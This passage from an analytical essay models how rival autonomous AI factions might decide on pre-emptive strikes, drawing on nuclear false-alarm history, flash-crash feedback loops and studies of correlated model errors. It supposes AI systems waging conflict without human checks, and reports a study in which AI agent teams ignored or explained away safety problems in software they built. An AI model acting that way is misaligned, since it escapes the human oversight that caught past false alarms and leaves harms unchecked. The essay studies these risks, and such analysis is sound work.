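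Faster execution gives A more time to decide. Suppose that in the missile case, where A has 20 minutes to decide, a reading arrives every 3 minutes. The sixth comes at 18 minutes and the seventh at 21, just too late. If A could cut its response time from 5 minutes to 3, it would have 22 minutes to decide and would see the seventh reading. On average, that reading would raise the probability of an attack above A's threshold if B is attacking, and lower it from 51% to about 39% if B is not. A faster weapon therefore makes a mistaken strike less likely in this case, provided A uses the saved time to wait.

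Deciding at the last moment also requires A to know how long its own reasoning will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which asked models to estimate how long tasks would take them, suggests that some language models judge this badly. A small model, Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated by a factor of 1.3 when it answered directly and 1.7 when it reasoned first, apparently because it did not allow for the time the reasoning took. OpenAI's GPT-5 still misjudged individual tasks by a factor of two to four after receiving feedback. A faction could instead use an ordinary clock and stop reasoning a little early, but it might then miss the last reading.

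### Ambiguity that thought can resolve

Fast reasoning does not make the seventh reading arrive any sooner, so the value of reasoning fast depends on why A is uncertain. The uncertainty is reasoning-limited if A already has the information that would settle the question but has not yet worked out what it means, and evidence-limited if that information has not arrived.

A may be able to interpret B's copying of data to distant sites without waiting for new evidence. Suppose A's records show that B did the same before every previous round of maintenance. A fast reasoner can find that pattern in years of logs before the deadline, and finding it changes the weight of a reading A already has. If one of the six readings proves to be worth −1 nat instead of 0.5, the probability of an attack falls from 51% to 19%. But if B has never behaved this way before and only its next move would reveal its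 intentions, A has to wait for that move however fast it thinks.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) draw the same distinction for language models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They prove that a model cannot gain information about the right answer by thinking longer without outside input. They also tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers were hard to find. When the model could search for documents, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers.

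Thinking can help a model recall facts that it has stored but cannot state directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking let models answer correctly on 40 to 65% of such facts, compared with less than 20% of facts they had not stored.

Thinking without evidence can also make a model overconfident. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that first guessed that an event was "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the wrong date. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could judge experts' confidence in scientific claims, mostly about the climate. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A system that looked up evidence was right 89.3% of the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may judge their own confidence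 better, but the proof by Zhao and colleagues does not depend on a model's skill. In the crisis example, unsupported confidence that raised A's estimate from 51% to 58% would be enough to start a war.

Evidence sometimes arrives quickly. In a network attack, A's own machines can report within milliseconds, so A may receive many readings in its one second of decision time. It may receive more than it can interpret, in which case faster reasoning would help. Reasoning can also help when A has to question B or a distant sensor, because A can use it to choose the most informative question.

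### Weak points in the rule

The threshold's reliability depends on the numbers used to calculate it, and A may be unable to measure all its losses on one scale. If B's attack would permanently end A's ability to pursue its goal, A might set b at 1,000 instead of 100, which would lower the threshold from 57% to about 8%. If A treated the loss as infinite, any suspicion would justify a strike, unless a mistaken strike could also lead to A's destruction. Ellsberg called his framework "at most" a machine for "asking useful questions" and for testing proposed answers.

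The prior is harder still to defend. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that probabilities based on little evidence may be "fuzzy", and Baum and colleagues declined to estimate the probability of nuclear war because it would take considerable guesswork. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* draws on records of deaths in past wars, but AI factions have no past wars to count. A small difference in the prior can change the decision. After six average readings, a prior of 5% leaves A at 51%, below the threshold, while a prior of 7% puts it at 60%, above the threshold. A has no way to tell 5% from 7%. It could strike only if even the lowest prior it finds plausible would justify a strike, but it would then ride out more real attacks.

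B may also control some of what A sees. The calculations assume that A's readings have fixed error rates, but if B knows A's threshold, it can hide its preparations until the evidence would come too late. The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Ford quotes, warned that quick reaction was especially open to "clever tactics on the part of the enemy". A third party could also forge signals. If A suspects deception, it should give each reading less weight, and it may not be able to work out which readings to distrust by thinking longer. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) measured how much two language models gained from reasoning before they answered. Without added information, the gains were about 10 and 13 percentage points. With misleading information, the first model gained only 2 or 3 points, and the second did worse than without reasoning.

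A's choice of rule can change the probability of an attack. Ford describes the argument that being able to launch quickly deters a deliberate attack, because the attacker cannot count on destroying the other side's missiles first. He distinguishes keeping this option from having a policy of using it. Under a Reagan administration directive, which the National Security Archive published, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch-on-warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do. A could leave B similarly unsure, but if B believed that A might strike on a false alarm, B would have more reason to strike first. The formula for a single decision leaves out both this incentive and the deterrent effect.

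The goals of an AI faction could also make c much smaller than it would be for a human leader. Most leaders would count killing innocent people in a mistaken strike as a terrible loss, but a faction might put no weight on its rival's survival. Suppose that 30 of the 80 units in c represent concern for B and for bystanders. Without that concern, c is 50, which is the harm to A itself, mainly from B's retaliation. The threshold is then 50/110, or 45%, and the six crisis readings that left A just short of striking now justify a strike. If a also included concern for B, removing it would lower the threshold further. But if A could ride out an attack with a loss of 50 instead of 100, its threshold would be 83% even if it cared nothing for B.

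## False alarms when no human checks the warning

The launch threshold matters only once a warning arrives, and so far every warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. The American record is the most detailed, partly because Congress investigated a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. People judged each of those warnings before anyone could order a launch. A has nobody to do this, so the record helps show how often warning systems err and what A loses without a human check.

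### How the American system handled a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described the system. Satellites gave the first warning of a launch, and ground radars provided a second check. If the data were ambiguous or threatening, duty officers at NORAD and three other command posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. Only the last stage, a "missile attack conference", included the president, and the United States had never held one.

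In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh estimated how long each step would take. The table gives her times in minutes after the enemy's launch.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Computers classify it as a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
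| NORAD's commander gives his assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| Time left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

Marsh allowed three minutes for crews to receive, check and carry out a launch order, then doubled this to cover shock, confusion and denial, so the last moment to give the order varies. If the missile came from a submarine, the president might have no time at all, because radar confirmation could come too late.

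According to Marsh's figures, officers at the first stage of this process held 17,796 routine conferences from 1977 to 1983, when a sensor had picked up something harmless or someone had adjusted the sensors. They held another 999 conferences, about 5% of the total, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only six alarms went on to a threat assessment conference.

The number of possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not mean that the system was getting worse. Hart and Goldwater describe the same trade-off that Schelling saw between mistaking seagulls for attacking aircraft and missing a real attack.

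### What raised the alarms and what settled them

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had got into the live warning display, as Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memorandum to President Carter that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts, who received satellite and radar data directly, saw no sign of such an attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

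The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Its display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's messages to the other command posts. The chip was randomly changing zeros to twos in the count of enemy missiles.

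Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The sensors wired directly to the command posts showed no hostile missiles, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Pentagon (Brzezinski, 1980).

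The response continued after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and an airborne command post in the Pacific still took off. A NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), puts about half an hour between the first display and the end of the last conference. Three days later, the same fault set off a second alarm while NORAD was trying to reproduce the first.

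On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported several missile launches from the United States after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden thinks the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not report the warning up the chain of command. He had no proof that the satellites were wrong, but he had been told to expect a massive strike, and he later explained that nobody would begin a war with just five missiles.

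Two less famous false alarms had other causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar reported an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine missile off Oregon. Odom took the telephone call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired real missiles in a training exercise. The area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). A second sensor would only have confirmed the launch, so the officers had to work out where the missile was going. A's unexplained signal resembles this case because B really is copying data and A has to find out why.

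### From a false alarm to a war

Marsh calculated how much safer it was to wait for a second kind of sensor. She counted the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and took the rate as one a year. If the president launched after a warning from only one kind of sensor, which Marsh calls launch-on-warning, an accidental war could come after as little as a year. If he waited for warnings from both satellites and radars, an accidental war would require two false alarms at once. For land-based missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave three minutes for a launch. With one alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 1 in 19,500. Marsh therefore expected at least 19,500 years to pass before an accidental war.

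This result depends on her assumption that the alarms are independent. If 1 false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Her count is also doubtful. She writes that in all six cases the sensor sites had detected no launch, but Hart and Goldwater's list includes the falling rocket body, which a radar did report, and the Soviet exercise.

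Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack had about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch-on-warning in a crisis, because missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one. The 50% is not the annual chance of nuclear war because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the model does not include an estimate of how likely a crisis is.

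In an earlier model, Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh objected that this ignored the people who had to decide. Her objection has less force when the model is applied to an AI faction, which might well retaliate automatically.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the whole chain from false alarm to mistaken launch for the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch. The model adds the rates of alternative events, such as a false alarm in calm times or one in a crisis. When events must happen together, such as a serious false alarm and a leader's decision to launch, it multiplies the rate of the alarm by the probability of the decision. It treats false alarms as a Poisson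 process, meaning they occur at random, independently and at a constant average rate.

In a crisis, the model treats an ordinary alarm as serious if nobody has resolved it by the time leaders must decide. If the decision time is w and officers take y on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time is

e^(−w/y),

where e is about 2.718. This formula follows from the assumption that an unresolved alarm is equally likely to be resolved in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. In the supplement, Barrett and colleagues let y range from 1 to 6 minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value.

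Decision time has a large effect. Marsh's figures include 999 possible threats, or about 143 a year and 12 in a 30-day crisis. With y at 3.5 minutes, the formula gives these results for one country.

| Decision time | Chance that one alarm outlasts it | Chance of at least one such alarm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 49% |
| 3 minutes | 42% | 99% |

The three rows have the same warning system and differ only in the time available to check its alarms. Barrett and colleagues found that moving missile submarines away from the other side's coast would reduce the risk by lengthening the decision time. If both countries did so, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

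Their preprint gives an average estimate of 2% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. The top of each range is hundreds or thousands of times the bottom, so the model is more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting a war.

### What the human step supplied

People contributed delay, a second opinion and reluctance, and a faction could replace some of these more easily than others.

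Delay helped because a few minutes of checking exposes most false alarms. Marsh called the length of the conferences a possible "blessing in disguise". If the system predicted an impact in 10 minutes and the officers were still talking after 15, there had probably been no launch. A can delay without any human by following a rule to wait until the last moment at which its response would still work.

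How much protection this gives depends on the ratio of w to y. In the earlier network attack, A has 1 second to decide. If A resolves alarms 1,000 times as fast as NORAD's officers, it takes 0.21 seconds on average, and about 0.9% of alarms outlast its decision time, which is slightly worse than the 0.3% for a leader with 20 minutes. If A has to question distant sites and takes half a second on average, the figure rises to 14%. Machine speed is dangerous here mainly when the decision time has shrunk more than the time needed to check.

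Human checks were valuable because people and machines made different mistakes. A faulty chip that turned zeros into twos did not impair an officer's ability to judge whether the resulting numbers made sense. Petrov judged the satellite warning using his knowledge of how a nuclear war was likely to begin, which was not part of the satellite data. An AI faction could store the same knowledge, but it would need a checker that could still use it when the system reading the sensors had malfunctioned.

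Reluctance is the hardest to measure. Marsh thought any president would hesitate to retaliate without high confidence in the warning. Barrett and colleagues found only one case in which a false alarm had reached the highest level, when Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile in 1995 and Russia did not launch. They used this case to estimate the probability of launching in calm times, which averaged one third. They had no cases for a crisis, so they allowed any probability from 0 to 1, with an average of one half.

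A faction that always struck when an alarm reached this level would have a strike probability of 1 in both calm and crisis. This would triple the calm-time part of the model's risk and double the crisis part. Each part accounts for about half of the 2% average, so the total would rise to roughly 5% a year. Human reluctance therefore cuts the risk in this model by a little more than half, but that result comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions. Faction A could build in similar reluctance by setting a higher launch threshold, if its goals gave it reason to.

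### Sensors or judgement

Forden gives sensors more credit than people for the decisions not to respond to false alarms. He argues that in 1979, June 1980 and 1995, the decision came when satellites showed no massive attack. In 1983, however, a poor satellite system caused the alarm. His evidence for 1995 is indirect, since he uses the satellites Russia had at the time to infer what President Yeltsin's display must have shown.

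If Forden is right, a faction with several independent sensors could do without a human check in most cases. The American response to the 1980 alarms supports him. Previously, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The new instructions usually required the officer to compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors first, and a simple program could make that comparison.

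Hart and Goldwater drew a different lesson from the same events. They wrote that the electronic part of the system had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". The sensors supplied the decisive evidence in 1980, but someone had to realise that NORAD's messages might contradict NORAD's own data. The system's designers had not expected such a contradiction, and NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to the other posts. The officers noticed the contradiction anyway, but a program that checked only for contradictions its designers expected would have missed it.

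A human check is less useful if people accept the machine's output without question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue, without testing the claim, that decision-makers who do not understand the limits of AI may rely on it too much in a crisis. The officers of 1979 and 1980 took precautions in response to false displays, but they kept checking and stopped well short of a launch.

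The record is also too small, and too fortunate, to show how reliable human judgement is. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the political scientist Scott Sagan's objection that the same alarms could have turned out worse during Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, when officials might have been jumpier. Forden himself thinks the Soviet Union might have launched in 1983 if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles instead of five.

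### Replacing the human with another AI

The obvious substitute for a human check is a second AI system that reviews the first one's verdict. Suppose that A's main system mistakes 1 in 100 harmless signals for an attack. If the second system errs just as often but independently, both will be wrong about 1 signal in 10,000. If it repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong about 1 in 200. An exact copy with the same data would probably repeat most of the mistakes.

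Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that progress in AI may not solve the problem.

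Forecasting is closer to A's task because the answer is not yet known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The standard formula for averaging equally correlated errors shows how much correlation reduces the benefit of adding forecasters. If n forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people, and a large crowd of them to almost 5.

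A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer. None of these tests involved warnings of attack, and questions with a tempting wrong answer may exaggerate the problem. But a real signal can also be misleading in this way, especially if a rival designed it to be.

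Teams of AI agents can also fail because each one leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and other times a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

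With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the software's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system for harmful results. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

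Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, worked better. The only reliable remedy combined this with a written statement of the safety requirements.

These were software projects with no rival and no deadline measured in seconds, so the gap may be a different size in a crisis. The mechanism could still appear if faction A split its warning system among many agents, one for each sensor, and made none of them responsible for checking whether B was really attacking. A could instead give that job to a single agent with the power to stop a strike. Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar division for people, separating the command that decides whether an attack is under way from the one that responds.

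A safety lead running on the same model would still share the main system's blind spots. To get something closer to Petrov's second opinion, A would need a checker with different training, its own connection to the sensors and the task of finding innocent explanations. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that different training alone would not be enough. Separate sensors are probably the more dependable safeguard, although they cannot reveal B's intentions.

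### More checks, more false alarms

Checking for attacks more often also produces more false alarms if the error rate per check stays the same. A faction might check 100 times a second. If one check in a billion wrongly reports an attack, the faction will have a false alarm about every 116 days on average. Two such factions will have one about every 58 days between them. A person who made one check a minute with the same error rate would raise a false alarm about once in 1,900 years.

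This calculation assumes that errors in different checks are independent, but checks a hundredth of a second apart use almost the same data. If a typical error lasts for 100 checks in a row, the same number of wrong checks produces one-hundredth as many alarms, or about one every 32 years. Each alarm then lasts a full second, which is all the time A has to decide in the network attack.

Errors that last for only one check are easy to remove. A could require two positive checks in a row, which would delay its response by a hundredth of a second. If 1 error in 1,000 persisted into the next check, the interval between false alarms would grow from 116 days to more than 300 years. An error repeated at every check, such as a consistent misreading of B's behaviour, would pass this test however many positive checks A required.

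Most false alarms would not lead to a strike, because A would resolve them in time. With a false alarm every 116 days and 0.9% of them outlasting the decision time, A would face an unresolved one about every 37 years. If A needed half a second to resolve an alarm, 14% would outlast the decision time, and it would face an unresolved one about every two years and four months. Whether A then struck would depend on its launch threshold and on how likely it had considered an attack before the alarm.

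With two factions, these intervals would halve only if each side's false alarms were independent of the other's. If A responds to a false alarm by moving data or disconnecting machines, B may mistake this for preparation to attack, so a single error could alarm both sides.

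## When two fast systems react to each other

An error that alarms both sides becomes more dangerous if each side reacts to the other's alarm. If A disconnects some of its machines and B takes precautions in response, those precautions look to A like further evidence of an attack. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) describes the same loop between states. One side's AI puts the chance of aggression at 70% and adopts a defensive stance. The other side's AI treats that stance as a warning, and its response seems to confirm the original prediction.

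A wrongly treats B's response as independent evidence when A itself caused it. Suppose A puts the probability of an attack at 5%, and then B goes on alert. If A assumes that a hostile B would do this 90% of the time and a peaceful B only 10%, the probability rises to 32%. But a peaceful B that has just watched A disconnect its machines might go on alert 80% of the time. With that figure in place of 10%, the probability rises only to 5.6%. A can work this out from what it already knows, so fast reasoning helps as long as A reasons before it reacts.

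### A model of two alert levels

A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let a side's alert level be a number for how far it has prepared for war, and suppose that each side sets its own level to g times the level it last saw in its rival. Each response counts as one exchange. After n exchanges,

alert level = starting level × gⁿ.

Each exchange between the two systems multiplies a disturbance by a factor g. If g is below 1, the disturbance dies out. With g = 0.8, it shrinks to less than a hundredth of its original size in 21 exchanges. If g is above 1, it grows until one side strikes or has nothing left to mobilise.

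| g | Exchanges for a hundredfold rise | At 10 milliseconds each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 94 | 0.9 seconds | 4 days |
| 1.2 | about 25 | 0.25 seconds | 1 day |
| 2 | about 7 | 0.07 seconds | 7 hours |

The two time columns describe the same escalation at different speeds. In this model, g alone determines whether the loop runs away, and speed determines whether anything outside the loop can stop it. A third party can mediate or one side can explain itself within a day, but not within a quarter of a second, which is why the fast version is a flash war. Because of signal delays, factions on opposite sides of the world would need at least 2.5 seconds for the same 25 exchanges.

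AI factions have no human supervisor to intervene, and A's own best reasoning may be too slow to do so. If simple rules control A's alert level, 25 exchanges could be over before a model running at 69 tokens per second had written 20 tokens. Those rules could then take A into a war that it would have rejected if it had had time to reason.

A slow feedback loop can also escalate out of control. In Altmann and Sauer's example from 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other for some weeks, until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Either seller could have stopped this at any time, but neither did until the price was absurd. Nobody bought the book, so the delay did no harm.

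Armed conflicts can escalate at human speed too. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes an exchange that began in February 2018 when Israel shot down an Iranian drone launched from Syria. Israel struck the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli fighter, and Israel then hit air defences and other military positions near Damascus. Russia eventually intervened and ended the exchange. It had time to do so because each step took far longer than a few milliseconds.

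The two sides may react with different strengths. If B's g is 1.5 and A's is 0.6, each round trip multiplies the disturbance by 0.9, so it dies out even though B overreacts. A can therefore stop the escalation without B's cooperation by reacting weakly, but it will also react weakly if B really is preparing to attack.

Two sides can still go to war even if their reactions to each other would eventually level off. Suppose each side sets its alert level at g times its rival's last level, plus 1 unit for general distrust. If g is below 1, both levels settle at 1/(1 − g), which is 2 units if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9. If either side would strike on seeing its rival at 8 units, only the pair with a g of 0.5 stays at peace.

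### When delay does the damage

In the alert model, a shorter lag only makes the same thing happen sooner, but in other feedback systems the lag itself causes overcorrection. For example, someone adjusting a shower that responds late will turn the tap too far, then too far back.

Suppose A wants to keep as many machines on guard as B does, and is 10 short. Every hour it corrects 80% of the shortfall it sees. With current information, the shortfall drops to 2 after one hour and 0.4 after two. With information that is two hours old, A keeps adding machines after it has caught up, until it has almost 16 too many. It then overcorrects until it is more than 21 short, and the swings keep growing. If the information were only one hour old, the swings would shrink. B would see each surplus as a build-up.

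Faster sensing and communication would therefore make this system more stable, but faster decisions alone would make it less stable. If A made the same 80% correction every half hour, still using two-hour-old information, its first overshoot would be about 32 machines instead of 16. A faction is most at risk of overshooting when it can act much faster than it can learn the results of its last action.

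### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer the best-documented cases of fast automated systems reacting to one another. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings of the official report on the 2010 flash crash, written jointly by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

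*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the rule created a loop in which the program's sales increased trading volume and higher volume made it sell faster. In terms of the alert model, the selling could sustain itself if each contract sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9% of 11 is roughly 1. That could happen if other traders quickly resold what they had bought, since every resale added to the volume.

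By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. In the last half-second the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, on sales of just 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

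Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

The role of the fast traders is disputed. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay on military AI from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls their algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in an early version of the E-mini study (2011) that fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse.

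In the later version, Kirilenko and colleagues compared how the 16 most active accounts traded, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before. The relationship between the accounts' trading and price changes stayed the same when prices collapsed. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. But they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell sharply.

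These findings are compatible because a trader can follow the same rule every day and still contribute to a crash on a day when everyone else is selling. A faction's rules for responding to B could likewise work well in every test and then fail in a crisis without any malfunction.

Accounts even differ on how the selling program traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study that found half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

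### Price jumps too fast for people

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to notice it and join the selling. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint by Neil Johnson and colleagues, looked for events that were over before anyone could respond. It reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011, or about 14 per trading day. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, each event lasted less than 1.5 seconds, changed the price by more than 0.8%, and included at least ten consecutive moves in the same direction.

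Such events became much more common at durations below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Their explanation was crowding, in which many algorithms do the same thing at once because few strategies are possible at such speeds.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a different conclusion from data on 100 heavily traded American shares. Using almost the same definition, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, of which 444 involved a single airline's shares on one day. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps came with small trading volumes. Most events occurred just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there were few orders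 to absorb a large trade. The pattern was similar in data from 2007 and 2008, when people did more of the trading. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that a momentary shortage of orders caused most of the jumps, and that fast traders reacting to one another probably did not.

This weakens but does not refute the case that markets already show flash wars on a small scale. Henrichs and colleagues could not see the full list of outstanding orders, and they did not rule out other mechanisms. The shortage may itself be a reaction, because algorithms can withdraw their orders when they detect danger. Slack is a faction's equivalent of a deep market. If A has spare machines and does not depend heavily on any one site, it can absorb an odd event without having to respond.

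### Pauses and batch auctions

Exchanges now have several ways to interrupt a fast loop. The E-mini safeguard paused trading for five seconds when a chain of orders was about to move the price outside a preset range of 6 points in either direction. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction that set a single starting price.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. It also notes that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept dropping. The timing suggests the pause helped, but the company was defending its own mechanism with evidence from a single afternoon, and shares also differ from the E-mini in other ways, such as trading on many exchanges at once.

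The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added halts for individual shares after 2010. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a current version for futures. When the main contract moves too fast, trading stops for a few seconds in the whole group of related contracts and their options. This prevents one market in the group from falling while a closely linked one is paused, as happened in 2010.

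Five seconds is too short for people to investigate a crash, but systems that take 10 milliseconds per exchange could complete 500 exchanges in that time. A faction that reasoned 1,000 times as fast as a person could do about 83 minutes of human thinking. A useful pause between AI factions might therefore be very short by human standards.

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges switch permanently to frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Most exchanges instead process orders one at a time as they arrive, which rewards tiny differences in speed. When news raises the value of a share, a slightly faster trader can buy at the old price before the seller updates it.

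In batch auctions, the order of arrival within an interval would not matter, so traders would have to compete on price. A trader who was 100 microseconds faster than the rest would benefit only if the news came in the last 100 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that is one chance in 1,000. Batch auctions would remove most of the reward for speed, but prices could still crash if everyone wanted to sell.

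### Slowing down without an exchange

A and B could agree to something similar, such as changing their alert levels only once a minute or waiting one second before responding to each other. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker that would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the total rose too fast, every side's AI systems would have to pause or scale back offensive action, while their surveillance continued.

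No central authority can impose such a pause in a war, so the essay suggests a treaty instead. It acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold that triggers a pause, and that the defender could lose some ground because of one. Altmann and Sauer doubt that inspectors could enforce limits on military software, because no state would open its code to them and a cheat could change it back within minutes. A delay created by physical distance would be harder to fake, but a one-second delay would require 200,000 kilometres of fibre.

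Whether the agreement could survive without enforcement depends on how much a side would gain by cheating. In the earlier example, A keeps 100 units of computing capacity in peace, 70 if it attacks first and 40 if B does. Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of ending in war if both sides keep to the delay, 10% if one secretly reacts faster, and 20% if both do. If only one side cheats, it strikes first in any war. Otherwise each side is equally likely to strike first, so A keeps an average of 55 units in a war. The table gives A's expected capacity in each case.

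| | B keeps to the delay | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the delay | 97.8 | 94 |
| A cheats | 97 | 91 |

A does better by keeping to the delay, whatever B does. Cheating would let A strike first in any war, but it would also make war more likely, and even a war that A starts leaves it worse off than peace. A fast trader, by contrast, can profit from its speed every day.

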